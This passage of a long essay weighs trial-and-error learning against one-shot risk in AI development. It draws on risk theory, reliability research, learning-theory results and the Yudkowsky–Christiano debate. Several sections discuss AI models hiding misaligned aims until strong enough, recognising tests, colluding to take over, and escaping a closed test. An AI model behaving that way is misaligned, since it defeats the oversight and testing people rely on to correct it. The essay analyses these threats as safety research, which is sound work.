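In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that people guarantee a technology against error before they try it. He wrote it four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when many readers would have thought the accident refuted him. Some people did defend this demand, including the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep out any technology until people had solved the problems it would create.

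Wildavsky's basic objection was that people learn by making errors, so a rule that forbids errors also prevents learning. People who must know how an action will turn out before they take it cannot do anything new. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. If fewer people try a technology, they make fewer mistakes to learn from, and more of its faults remain.

He also thought foresight was unreliable and expensive. To prove that no harm will occur, investigators must rule out hypothetical dangers one by one, and these vastly outnumber the dangers that have appeared. In an encyclopedia article on risk for Econlib, an online economics library, he and Adam Wildavsky wrote that anticipation requires knowledge people often lack: what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse.

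Precaution also uses resources that could have improved safety elsewhere. The Econlib article cites a calculation by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this view, an expensive safety rule can make people poorer and so cause more deaths than it prevents. Wildavsky argued that higher energy prices would hurt the poor most, because they need resources to improve their health as well as their incomes.

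Huber's comparison probably makes money look more protective than it is, because healthy people tend to earn more. The Econlib article's own figures also show what prevention can do. Annual typhoid deaths in the United States fell from about 27 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 0.1 in 1950, and cities achieved much of that by filtering and chlorinating their water. Wealth helped to pay for the waterworks, but officials also knew the harm, how common it was and how to prevent it, which are the article's three requirements for anticipation. A new danger often won't meet all three.

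Wildavsky's alternative was resilience, which he defined as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. Resilience needs general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, that people can apply to problems nobody predicted. It also benefits from variety. He feared that heavy precaution would drive small organisations out of business and leave a few large ones, which would respond to a surprise in the same way and so could all be wrong at once. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's later book, describes the process he preferred, in which very large numbers of people make small forays into the unknown, some of these forays end badly, and society learns from them.

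That description depends on the forays being small. If one foray could be disastrous for everyone, having many people make their own attempts would increase the danger.

### Where Wildavsky drew the line

Wildavsky said the choice was how to balance anticipation and resilience, and that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. In energy policy, he wanted to guard against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they occurred. He opposed relying on any single source of energy and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

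A year earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had considered a society that loses confidence in its institutions or its surroundings. People might then believe that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. If so, Wildavsky and Weiner wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) again accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better. A 1988 review from the Cato Institute pointed out that risk managers already used both approaches.

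These concessions leave room for claim B, that AI could fail in a way that nobody could learn from. By Wildavsky's own definition, resilience begins after something has gone wrong, so it needs survivors with resources. He would probably have asked for good reasons to put AI among the most dangerous evils, which is reasonable. If any conceivable chance of irreversible disaster outweighed everything else, we would have to reject every new technology, including those that protect people from other disasters.

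He also argued that erring on the side of caution counts the same harm twice, because a proper risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is. This is fair if the assessment has given the worst outcome its full weight. Besides its immediate damage, an irrecoverable failure takes away everything that people could have learned and built afterwards. Assessors who leave out that loss underestimate the harm, and extra caution may partly make up for their mistake.

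Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had been combining the two approaches for years. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and found a fairly sensible process where they had expected mismanagement, though regulators often applied the process incompletely. Regulators tried to prevent accidents and to limit the damage from those they had failed to foresee. When uncertain, they sometimes assumed the worst. They tested for harm instead of simply waiting for it, and they set priorities among risks too numerous to study equally.

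Safety measures that limit damage make trial and error possible where it would otherwise be too dangerous. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, managers, maintenance staff, operators and designers had all made mistakes. The accident was a financial disaster for the plant's owner, but the average radiation dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1% of what they receive in a year from natural and other background sources. Because precautions had kept the accident survivable, the industry could learn from it.

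Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the good record could still owe something to luck, and that some harm might not have appeared yet. The record also did not extend to other countries. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people.

### Organisations that cannot afford a first error

Some organisations have to perform well without ever having the accident that would teach them most. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, organisation theorists had largely assumed that groups learn by trial and error, so they became curious about groups in which "the first error was the last trial". Researchers at Berkeley, including La Porte and Consolini (1991) in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, studied three organisations of roughly this kind: the American air traffic control system, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and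 the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

All three were far more reliable than existing theory predicted. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. The Berkeley researchers found organisations that ran hazardous systems of this sort almost without error. They did this partly by changing who gave orders depending on whether conditions were normal, busy or an emergency.

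High-reliability organisations learn from errors, but they arrange for those errors to be small. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft several miles apart. If two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, that counts as an error and can be investigated, even if the pilots were never in danger. The wide margin means that a mistake that might otherwise have caused a collision is survivable, visible and traceable. Drills and simulators do something similar, because a trainee can crash a simulated aircraft and try again.

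This is some evidence that a critical try needn't be blind, but these organisations were mostly running familiar technology. Naval pilots had been landing on carriers for decades, and many had died while the Navy worked out how to do it. Air traffic controllers had inherited rules shaped by earlier collisions. People can learn from a near miss only if they know what a collision would look like and can tell how close they came to one.

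Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research. Reliability and safety are different properties. A valve that opens every time an operator presses the button is perfectly reliable, but it will also open when the operator presses the button at the wrong moment. An organisation can follow its procedures without error and still have a disaster if the procedures are wrong for an unexpected situation.

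### How small risks add up

If an organisation's first serious failure would be its last, even a small risk on each try becomes a large risk over many tries. Suppose each critical try carries a chance *p* of irrecoverable failure. The chance of surviving *n* tries is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%.

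People should get better with practice, so the risk may change from one try to the next. Let *p*ₖ be the risk of the *k*th try, given that everyone has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving *n* tries is the product

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The tries don't have to be independent, because each *p*ₖ already takes the earlier tries into account. This table compares four cases in which the first try always has a 1% risk:

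| Risk of the *n*th try | Survive 100 tries | Survive 10,000 | Survive 1 million | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/√*n* | 83% | 14% | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| 0.01/*n* | 95% | 91% | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/*n*² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The sum of the risks decides the outcome. For a small risk, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the chance of survival is approximately

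e^−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ).

If the sum of the probabilities of failure on each try grows without limit, the chance of survival approaches zero. If the sum stays finite and no single try is certain to fail, there is some chance of surviving forever.

The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. But it grows so slowly that, with a risk of 0.01/*n*, the chance of survival would not drop to 50% until roughly 10³⁰ tries. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. So with a risk of 0.01/*n*², the total risk over all time is about 1.6%, which leaves the 98% in the table.

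We only need to survive a finite number of tries, so in practice the number of tries and the size of the early risks matter more than the distant future. If each of ten critical tries carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90%. Someone who can't lower the risk per try can still improve the odds by making fewer critical tries.

The 0.01/√*n* case is the most likely to mislead people. After a million tries, the average risk has been 0.002% per try, and the latest try has a risk of only 0.001%. That improvement would look excellent if people could recover from each error. But the chance of getting that far without an irrecoverable error was about two in a billion. When errors are irrecoverable, the total risk over all tries has to be low, not just the average.

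The formula also doesn't explain why the risk would fall at all. People can't learn from the irrecoverable failure itself, and survival teaches them little. If someone starts out thinking that every level of risk is equally likely and that the risk never changes, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of failure on the next try at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in a row. After 100 successes that is still about 1%. These estimates fall about as fast as 1/*n*, so their sum grows without limit, and a record of survival alone never gives this person reason to expect to survive for ever. To do better, people need another source of knowledge, such as smaller errors, near misses or a theory they can trust.

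### A learner that asks for help

Learning theorists have studied what such a source of knowledge can achieve. In online learning, a program repeatedly meets a situation, chooses an action and uses what it observes to choose better next time. Theorists judge it by its regret, which is how far its results fall short of a reference policy's. They are normally satisfied if the average regret per step goes to zero, but the 0.01/√*n* case shows why that isn't enough here.

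In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set the stricter goal of making total regret go to zero. In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. By "catastrophe" they mean any irreparable harm, such as a robotic car crash.

If a learner can find out what an action does only by trying it, it has no safe way to start. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which until it has chosen and can no longer change the outcome. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because the learner can't get the information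 it needs without taking the risk.

Both papers therefore give the learner a mentor, which it can ask at any step to demonstrate what to do in that situation. To count as self-sufficient, the learner must ask for help on a smaller share of steps as the total number of steps, *T*, increases. The learner never directly observes how risky its actions are, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

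The learner also has to apply what the mentor showed it in one situation to similar situations. The papers assume this is possible and call the assumption local generalisation. If the learner is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor would do in a different situation, *x*′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the right action would have given by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, where *L* is a constant. An action that was safe in one situation is therefore probably safe in similar ones, but becomes less trustworthy as the distance grows.

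Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any learner that only rarely asks its mentor questions as time goes on is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no clue about the others. A learner that asks too few questions has to guess in most sections and is often wrong.

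An example with made-up numbers shows how this goes wrong. It has a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with *L* equal to 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the learner guesses wrongly on roughly 450,000 steps. No single wrong guess is very dangerous, and the average risk is only 1 in 40,000. But the risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of survival is e^−11.25, or about 1 in 77,000.

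The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a family that is simple enough to learn. Theorists measure this simplicity with the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and situations don't cluster too tightly, a fairly natural algorithm makes total regret and the share of steps with questions both go to zero as *T* grows. The learner mostly follows a standard method that favours rules which have matched the mentor's answers so far, and this keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks for help whenever a situation is too far from anything it has asked about, which limits the harm from each mistake.

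The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If *n* is now the number of features that describe a situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). With one feature and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds are 1% regret and 100,000 questions. With ten features, they are about 52% and 720,000. A real learner might do much better, but most real situations have more than ten features.

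The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, which a learner might manage in some settings by doing nothing. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues added a task and showed that, under similar assumptions, a learner can also earn nearly as much average reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. This holds even if some states are impossible to leave, nobody can reset the learner to the start, and it never sees exactly the same situation twice. They believe this may be the first formal proof of its kind.

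### Who could be society's mentor?

The model fits some uses of AI well. Plaut and colleagues mention an AI surgeon with a human doctor ready to take over, and a self-driving car with a backup driver. In both cases the mentor already knows how to do the job. A society developing AI more capable than people would have no such mentor, because nobody has done it before.

Theory and experiments on weaker systems could partly replace the expert. The mentor in this model also doesn't need to be brilliant, as long as its choices are safe. A policy of declining any step that looks too unfamiliar could serve as the mentor, if declining is itself safe and people can accept the consequences of the delay.

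Society would also have to recognise when a step is unfamiliar. The learner in these papers can measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, but even this is difficult. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. They usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a learner that compared only their sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. People comparing two generations of AI may not know which differences matter. The real world also has more than one learner, and a company that asks for help can't make its competitors ask.

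The impossibility result is about the worst case, in which the world is arranged so that lessons from one section never apply to another. The real world is far more regular, and people start with a good deal of knowledge, so the result doesn't imply that AI development will end badly. It does refute the idea that enough small steps will always make a learner safe. For high-stakes uses of AI, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

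## Would there be only one chance with AI more capable than people?

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky based his case for safety by design partly on how fast an AI might improve itself, but his later argument doesn't depend on speed. He argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone if it turned against them. Its developers will have some theory of why it won't turn against people, but they can test that theory only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The theory must then hold for systems that are strong enough, which nobody can test safely beforehand.

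Yudkowsky made this case at length in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. It is a strong form of claim B because it concedes that developers may run as many experiments as they like, that progress may be smooth, and that most mistakes along the way may be harmless.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) had earlier made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, which compared AI safety with computer security. Security engineers try to reduce the number of successful attacks, since a company can usually recover from one. A single failure with a superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery, so the number of failures would have to be zero. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought that giving an almost finished product to volunteers to find faults, as software companies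 often do, would be a bad way to test a superintelligence. But they also held that every security system fails eventually. If that is true, a system with safety designed in would fail too, so their argument supports not building a superintelligence more than it supports claim C.

Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He thought ordinary science could solve every difficulty on his list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. As an example, he noted that researchers built neural networks for decades with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid before they discovered and adopted the ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The ReLU works better in most networks. Yudkowsky expects people to be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

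### Two space probes and a line of forts

*Irretrievability* draws on three failures by serious organisations that had prepared carefully.

NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. No technician could reach it there, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, with the battery wearing out, controllers sent an update to change how far it discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The mistake had cut off the radio link that the engineers needed to correct it. Yudkowsky compares a mechanism for correcting mistakes to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold up its weight but don't remove it. Like Viking's radio link, an off switch for an AI or a way to retrain it would be useful against every fault except one that disabled it.

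The example shows that one bad correction can end a mission, not that remote correction usually fails. NASA had planned for about ninety days of work on the surface and got more than six years.

Mars Observer is an example of how something new can fail. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked slowly past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But its tests hadn't reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Because of this difference between test and flight conditions, known as a distribution shift, the probe failed even though its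 engineers understood it far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Yudkowsky grants that the probe got as far as it did because of what NASA had learned earlier.

He uses the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929, as an example of having no second try. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes because they expected the forest to delay an invader for at least three days, and probably a week, which would give their troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell.

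Yudkowsky thinks this also answers some common objections. France could lose any number of skirmishes and keep fighting, but it had only one try at the war as a whole. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France had no time to study the first and rebuild its forts before the next arrived. France had also learned from experience, but some of the lessons it took from the First World War were wrong.

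### What the French were trying to do

Commenters on *Irretrievability* corrected this account. One of them, drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux, explained that France built the forts to make Germany attack through Belgium, where the French army could fight one decisive battle away from French soil. France never expected the line to win the war alone. The plan largely worked, but the French army lost the battle. French leaders had also expected defeat to mean losing some colonies and paying Germany's debts, and did not foresee an occupation of Paris.

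Another reader pointed to Eben-Emael, a Belgian fortress that German troops captured by landing gliders on it and using a new kind of explosive charge. The reader mistakenly called it the hardest part of the Maginot Line, but its fall still shows how an attacker can beat a defence with a method that its builders hadn't imagined. Replying to the corrections, Yudkowsky said that French war games had shown a German attack through the Ardennes might succeed, that the high command had dismissed the result, and that this was enough to lose the war.

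The corrected story may fit AI better than the original. France accepted a decisive battle partly because its leaders thought defeat would be tolerable, so they mistook something close to a critical try for an ordinary one. An AI company could make the same mistake about a training run. But France was in a better position than humanity would be, because it had allies who were still fighting and gave it another chance in 1944, while humanity as a whole has no allies.

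Another comment makes a stronger objection, which is that Germany also had only one try and succeeded. Every war is a single try for both sides, and one of them often wins, so we can't judge how likely failure is from the fact that there is only one try. That depends on how much conditions change between the tests and the real event, and on how hard the task is.

### What a weak AI cannot show

Yudkowsky thinks AI is an exceptionally bad case on both counts. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a sensible thief will repay the ten dollars. Similarly, an AI that is too weak to overpower people will know this if it reasons correctly. It may behave well because its aims are good or because it would lose if it didn't, and testing its behaviour may not show which.

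Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding bad aims until it can act on them. A model with good aims passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a model hiding bad aims is skilful enough to pass just as often, the probability stays at 20% however many times the developer repeats the test. If it passes only half the time, five independent passes bring the probability down to about 0.8%. The value of testing therefore depends on catching this behaviour while models are still bad at hiding their aims.

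Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on forecasting AI, added in the comments that rockets and cars don't try to work out whether they are in a test. Engineers can test a rocket with a dummy of an astronaut's weight because the rocket will behave the same way. He suggested that testing an advanced AI is more like testing a spacecraft whose software contains a hidden variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 only when real astronauts are on board. Some models can already tell, though imperfectly, when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

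To illustrate how hard he thinks the task is, Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start from a design that should work according to well-understood science, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for superintelligence either, so a wise engineer wouldn't try to build it with anything like today's methods.

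This bears on claim C. Yudkowsky expects any serious project to experiment, and he says mathematics cannot prove an AI safe. Critics often describe him as wanting developers to get everything right from pure theory, but he says he never held that view. He concludes from claim B that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, which doesn't settle how people might eventually make one safe.

His argument is most convincing for an AI that has aims of its own and hides them. One commenter observed that misalignment can also mean gaming a score or blundering in an unfamiliar situation, and thought such failures wouldn't be existential. That seems right for most of them, although a blunder by a system in charge of something important enough could still be very bad. How worried people should be therefore depends partly on how likely a misaligned AI is to scheme, which researchers can study in existing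 models.

### What people could learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, is a useful critic of Yudkowsky because he shares much of his pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also agreed that people must get alignment, making an AI behave as its developers intend, right on the first critical try. But he rejected a second claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment before that try, and thought Yudkowsky often slid from the first claim to the second.

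Christiano expected people to learn a lot from experiments. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and standards they couldn't yet meet for understanding the inside of a network, so they could tell whether they were making progress. They could also study in advance how an AI might change its outward behaviour to look aligned. He accepted that this problem would hide the others if it went unsolved, but if researchers solved it, they could go on to study the rest.

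He saw no reason why the foreseeable ways of building AI would require a sudden leap from low to high intelligence. Developers keep training as ability increases, so each round starts close to the last. He also doubted that an AI could conceal dangerous abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive things over those that hold back. By the time an AI can do something extremely dangerous, people will probably have seen an earlier one do something slightly less impressive.

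Earlier AIs could also help with alignment research. Christiano expected AI to be useful for proposing ideas and finding flaws in them well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

Christiano's analogy was to breeding humans for friendliness and obedience. He guessed that such humans would probably stay friendly across the range of abilities that people have today. With careful breeders, he thought the process might break down only at a level very far beyond that range. So he did expect lessons to stop carrying over at some point, but at a much higher level of ability than Yudkowsky does.

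Some of his worries were institutional. Engineers usually settle their disagreements by seeing what works, and they have to pay attention when something fails. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, was more hopeful. In a 2022 comment on Christiano's essay, he argued that many commercial uses might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Both could be right about different faults, because customers will notice a power cut but can't tell when an AI is waiting for a better opportunity to act against them.

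Marks also thought the phrase "first critical try" played down the value of trial and error on tries that aren't critical. He thought AI systems might try to deceive people before they could do it competently, like the clumsy model in the example of the developer's tests. That would give researchers some chances to practise.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, made a similar point in *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024): people can still learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, which could include catching an AI trying to take over. Carlsmith tied the first critical try to the first moment when AIs could take over if they tried. Under that definition, people have some control over whether the moment comes. They might, for example, prevent any single AI from ever being in a position to take over.

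An AI planning a takeover couldn't rehearse it either, as a reader of *Irretrievability* pointed out, and people would learn from a failed attempt. This gives people a real advantage, but the AI's successors may try again if it fails, while people may not get another chance if it succeeds. A series of feeble attempts might also persuade people that takeovers are easy to stop.

### Whether they would learn enough

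Yudkowsky's defenders reply that these critics have answered the wrong question. Nobody in this debate thinks that experiments are useless, and the question is whether developers will learn enough from them in time. One defender gave the example of a painter who asks whether the month's sales will cover her rent. Telling her that sales help pay the rent is no use, because she knows that already and wants to compare the two amounts. NASA learned a great deal before it launched Mars Observer, but it still lost the probe.

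The reply is fair, but the examples can show only that careful people sometimes fail on a first try, not how often. Mars Observer failed after a particular amount of preparation, while other first attempts have succeeded, including the first crewed landing on the Moon. A researcher in the same discussion objected that how much carries over from weaker AI to stronger AI is a matter of degree, and that *Irretrievability* does not establish the degree.

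In the 2026 comments, Marks restated his position that each level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can change this probability substantially. This work includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting the weaker AIs to do useful research. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the next systems are. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries. He complains that Yudkowsky describes ways preparation can fail but rarely engages with the best reasons for expecting it to work.

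Kokotajlo proposed treating "first" as a matter of degree. Launching the first rocket ever to reach orbit is much more of a first try than sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown. According to a former aerospace engineer in the comments, about half of the early CubeSats, which are cheap satellites often built by students, either never made contact after launch or failed within days, but the failure rate later fell to about a fifth. The engineer gave much of the credit to companies that launched many copies of one design and to teams that bought parts which had already flown, both of which made each launch less of a first try.

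AI developers also reuse much of what worked before, but each new model usually combines several changes in architecture, data and training. Kokotajlo argued that even these ordinary changes matter, since small changes to a rocket have caused large failures. Advanced AIs working together would also encounter new ideas and arguments at a rate no test had reproduced, and their aims might shift as a result.

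He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next one and could get it wrong. If there were only one, and the developers were no more over-optimistic than people usually are about their own projects, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. If two such independent tries both had to succeed, the chance would fall to four-ninths, or about 44%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race ahead on their present plans, mainly because of the race and how little anyone understands these systems. These are one forecaster's judgements, and he said he had no good quantitative way to reach them.

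The number of tries need not keep growing. In the comments, Yudkowsky allowed that AIs able to stabilise the world, and wise enough to notice when they couldn't align their successors, would count as a victory. That would be far short of perfection, but somebody would still have to build those AIs.

Kokotajlo described two ways to improve the odds. Very realistic tests that the model couldn't recognise as tests would make a later critical try less of a first one. Monitoring, several layers of protection and rewards for cooperative AIs could make a failure survivable, so that the try was no longer critical. He also hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might reveal a problem in time to stop it.

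Measurement should help settle part of the dispute. Researchers can take a safety method that worked on one model, apply it unchanged to the next two or three generations, and record how often it still works. Christiano and Marks have a stronger case if it nearly always does, and Yudkowsky has a stronger one if it often breaks after one generation. One reader with an interest in forecasting asked whether safety staff at the leading companies learn a great deal from model to model, and said their answer would be important evidence. Such evidence would give people something to extrapolate from, but it would come from models that can't yet take over, and the most important question is what happens with models that can.

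### Does it help if progress is gradual?

OpenAI doesn't expect there to be one decisive moment to get right. In its March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it had changed its view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It had once imagined AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. It now regarded the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make each system safe by studying the one before it, and releasing systems step by step is part of making them safe.

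OpenAI listed "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible results of failure, and said that lessons from earlier models were useful but not definitive for later ones. If a future model were too risky to release in the usual way, the company might test it in a closed setting, limit it to trusted users or release only what the AI had made. OpenAI believed that more intelligent systems could help align a superintelligence, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this.

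*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, in a personal capacity, objects that continuous progress need not be slow. It points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend people would have predicted from past data, and such a trend can still be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years, which doesn't seem to leave much time for corrections.

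The researcher also thought OpenAI had put the burden of proof on the wrong people. A company that believes its product might cause extinction should have to show that it won't, instead of treating uncertainty as permission to continue. The researcher was particularly concerned about the plan to have AI solve alignment. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do that or to cause a catastrophe, so nobody knows which capability will come first. Christiano's hope for help from earlier AIs also depends on which comes first.

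Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a related complaint about the company's account of its own past. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019 but at first withheld it because of worries about misuse. The 2025 statement attributed this decision to the old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage said that belief had nothing to do with it, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that the new account made caution look alarmist, so that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent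 and each changes only a little. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

A little arithmetic shows when gradual progress helps. Let *D* be the distance, measured in AI capability, between the point where a kind of fault first becomes visible and the point where it becomes irrecoverable. If capability rises at speed *v*, people have a warning time of *D*/*v*. Let *L* be the time they need to trace the fault, repair it and check the repair. They will be in time only if

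*L* < *D*/*v*.

Suppose *D* is three generations of models and *L* is eighteen months. If a new generation arrives every eight months, people have twenty-four months and finish with six to spare. If one arrives every four months, they have twelve months and finish six months too late. Progress is equally gradual in both cases, because the step from each model to the next is the same small size.

If the AI helpers Christiano discusses double the speed of progress and also halve the time that repairs take, the two effects cancel out. People gain only if AI speeds up safety work more than everything else. Some parts of *L* are hard to shorten, such as passing a law or watching how a system behaves over a year of use, so equal help for both kinds of research could still leave people worse off.

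For some dangers *D* is close to zero, because the first visible sign is the disaster itself. A commenter on *Irretrievability* gave the example of the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the planned power, then one with a fifth, and so on would not have helped, since each test would only have shown that the atmosphere had not caught fire yet. Anyone who relies on small steps in AI needs a reason to think that signs of danger will appear before the disaster.

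Another reader described all three of Yudkowsky's examples as failures to correct course quickly enough. Viking lost its only channel for correction. Mars Observer had no sensor to reveal the fault that built up over eleven months and led to an explosion. France expected the Germans to move more slowly than they did, and its own troops to move faster. This seems a better framing than whether AI progress is sudden or gradual, because people can try to measure how quickly faults appear and how long repairs take.

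### Many AIs instead of one

Some people think the idea of a single AI that overpowers humanity is mistaken. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain a normal technology under human control. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, groups AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons in an interview reproduced as *Plural AI* (2026). He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he worries most that a government or company will use the fear of AI to concentrate power in its own hands. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI called for full control over printing presses because they could spread serious evils.

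Naam wants many AIs from competing developers, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People could use one developer's AI to check another's, so no single blind spot would be fatal, and ordinary defenders would have good tools to secure their own systems. He still expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and he says every technology has done some damage.

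Naam's worry about power resembles claim B, because if a regime used AI to make itself impossible to remove, that failure would also be irrecoverable, even if everyone survived. Anyone who wants to prevent a disaster by putting one authority in charge of AI has to consider this risk, since nobody could correct that authority.

His remedy depends on the AIs having different weaknesses, as Wildavsky's argument for variety did. Suppose that each of five AIs has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous act by another system. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it about once in 100,000 times. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all five miss it, they will all fail at least 5% of the time. Shared flaws are quite likely when developers use similar data and training methods. Carlsmith's essay also considers whether a group of AIs could take over by working together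 even if no single AI could do so alone.

Yudkowsky expects several superintelligences to cooperate. They could divide the gains among themselves, and he sees no reason why the bargain would leave anything for people. In any case, he argues that relying on AIs to restrain one another is a plan for passing the critical try, and if it fails, nobody gets to try another. The second point is sound, but it applies equally to every other plan, including a ban.

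Once people have copied an open-weight model's weights, its developer can't recall them, so a fault found later may stay in circulation for good. This does no lasting harm while the models are too weak to do anything irreversible, but it becomes a serious problem if they gain that ability, because releasing the weights will already have removed one way to correct the models.

Naam has said he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That's a fair test, although a group of AIs could pose such a risk even if no single model did. The evidence would also have to persuade him before a successful takeover, while there was still time to act. A model that broke out of a closed test and took control of computers its testers had never given it might do that.

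## Can AI cause a disaster while it is still being developed?

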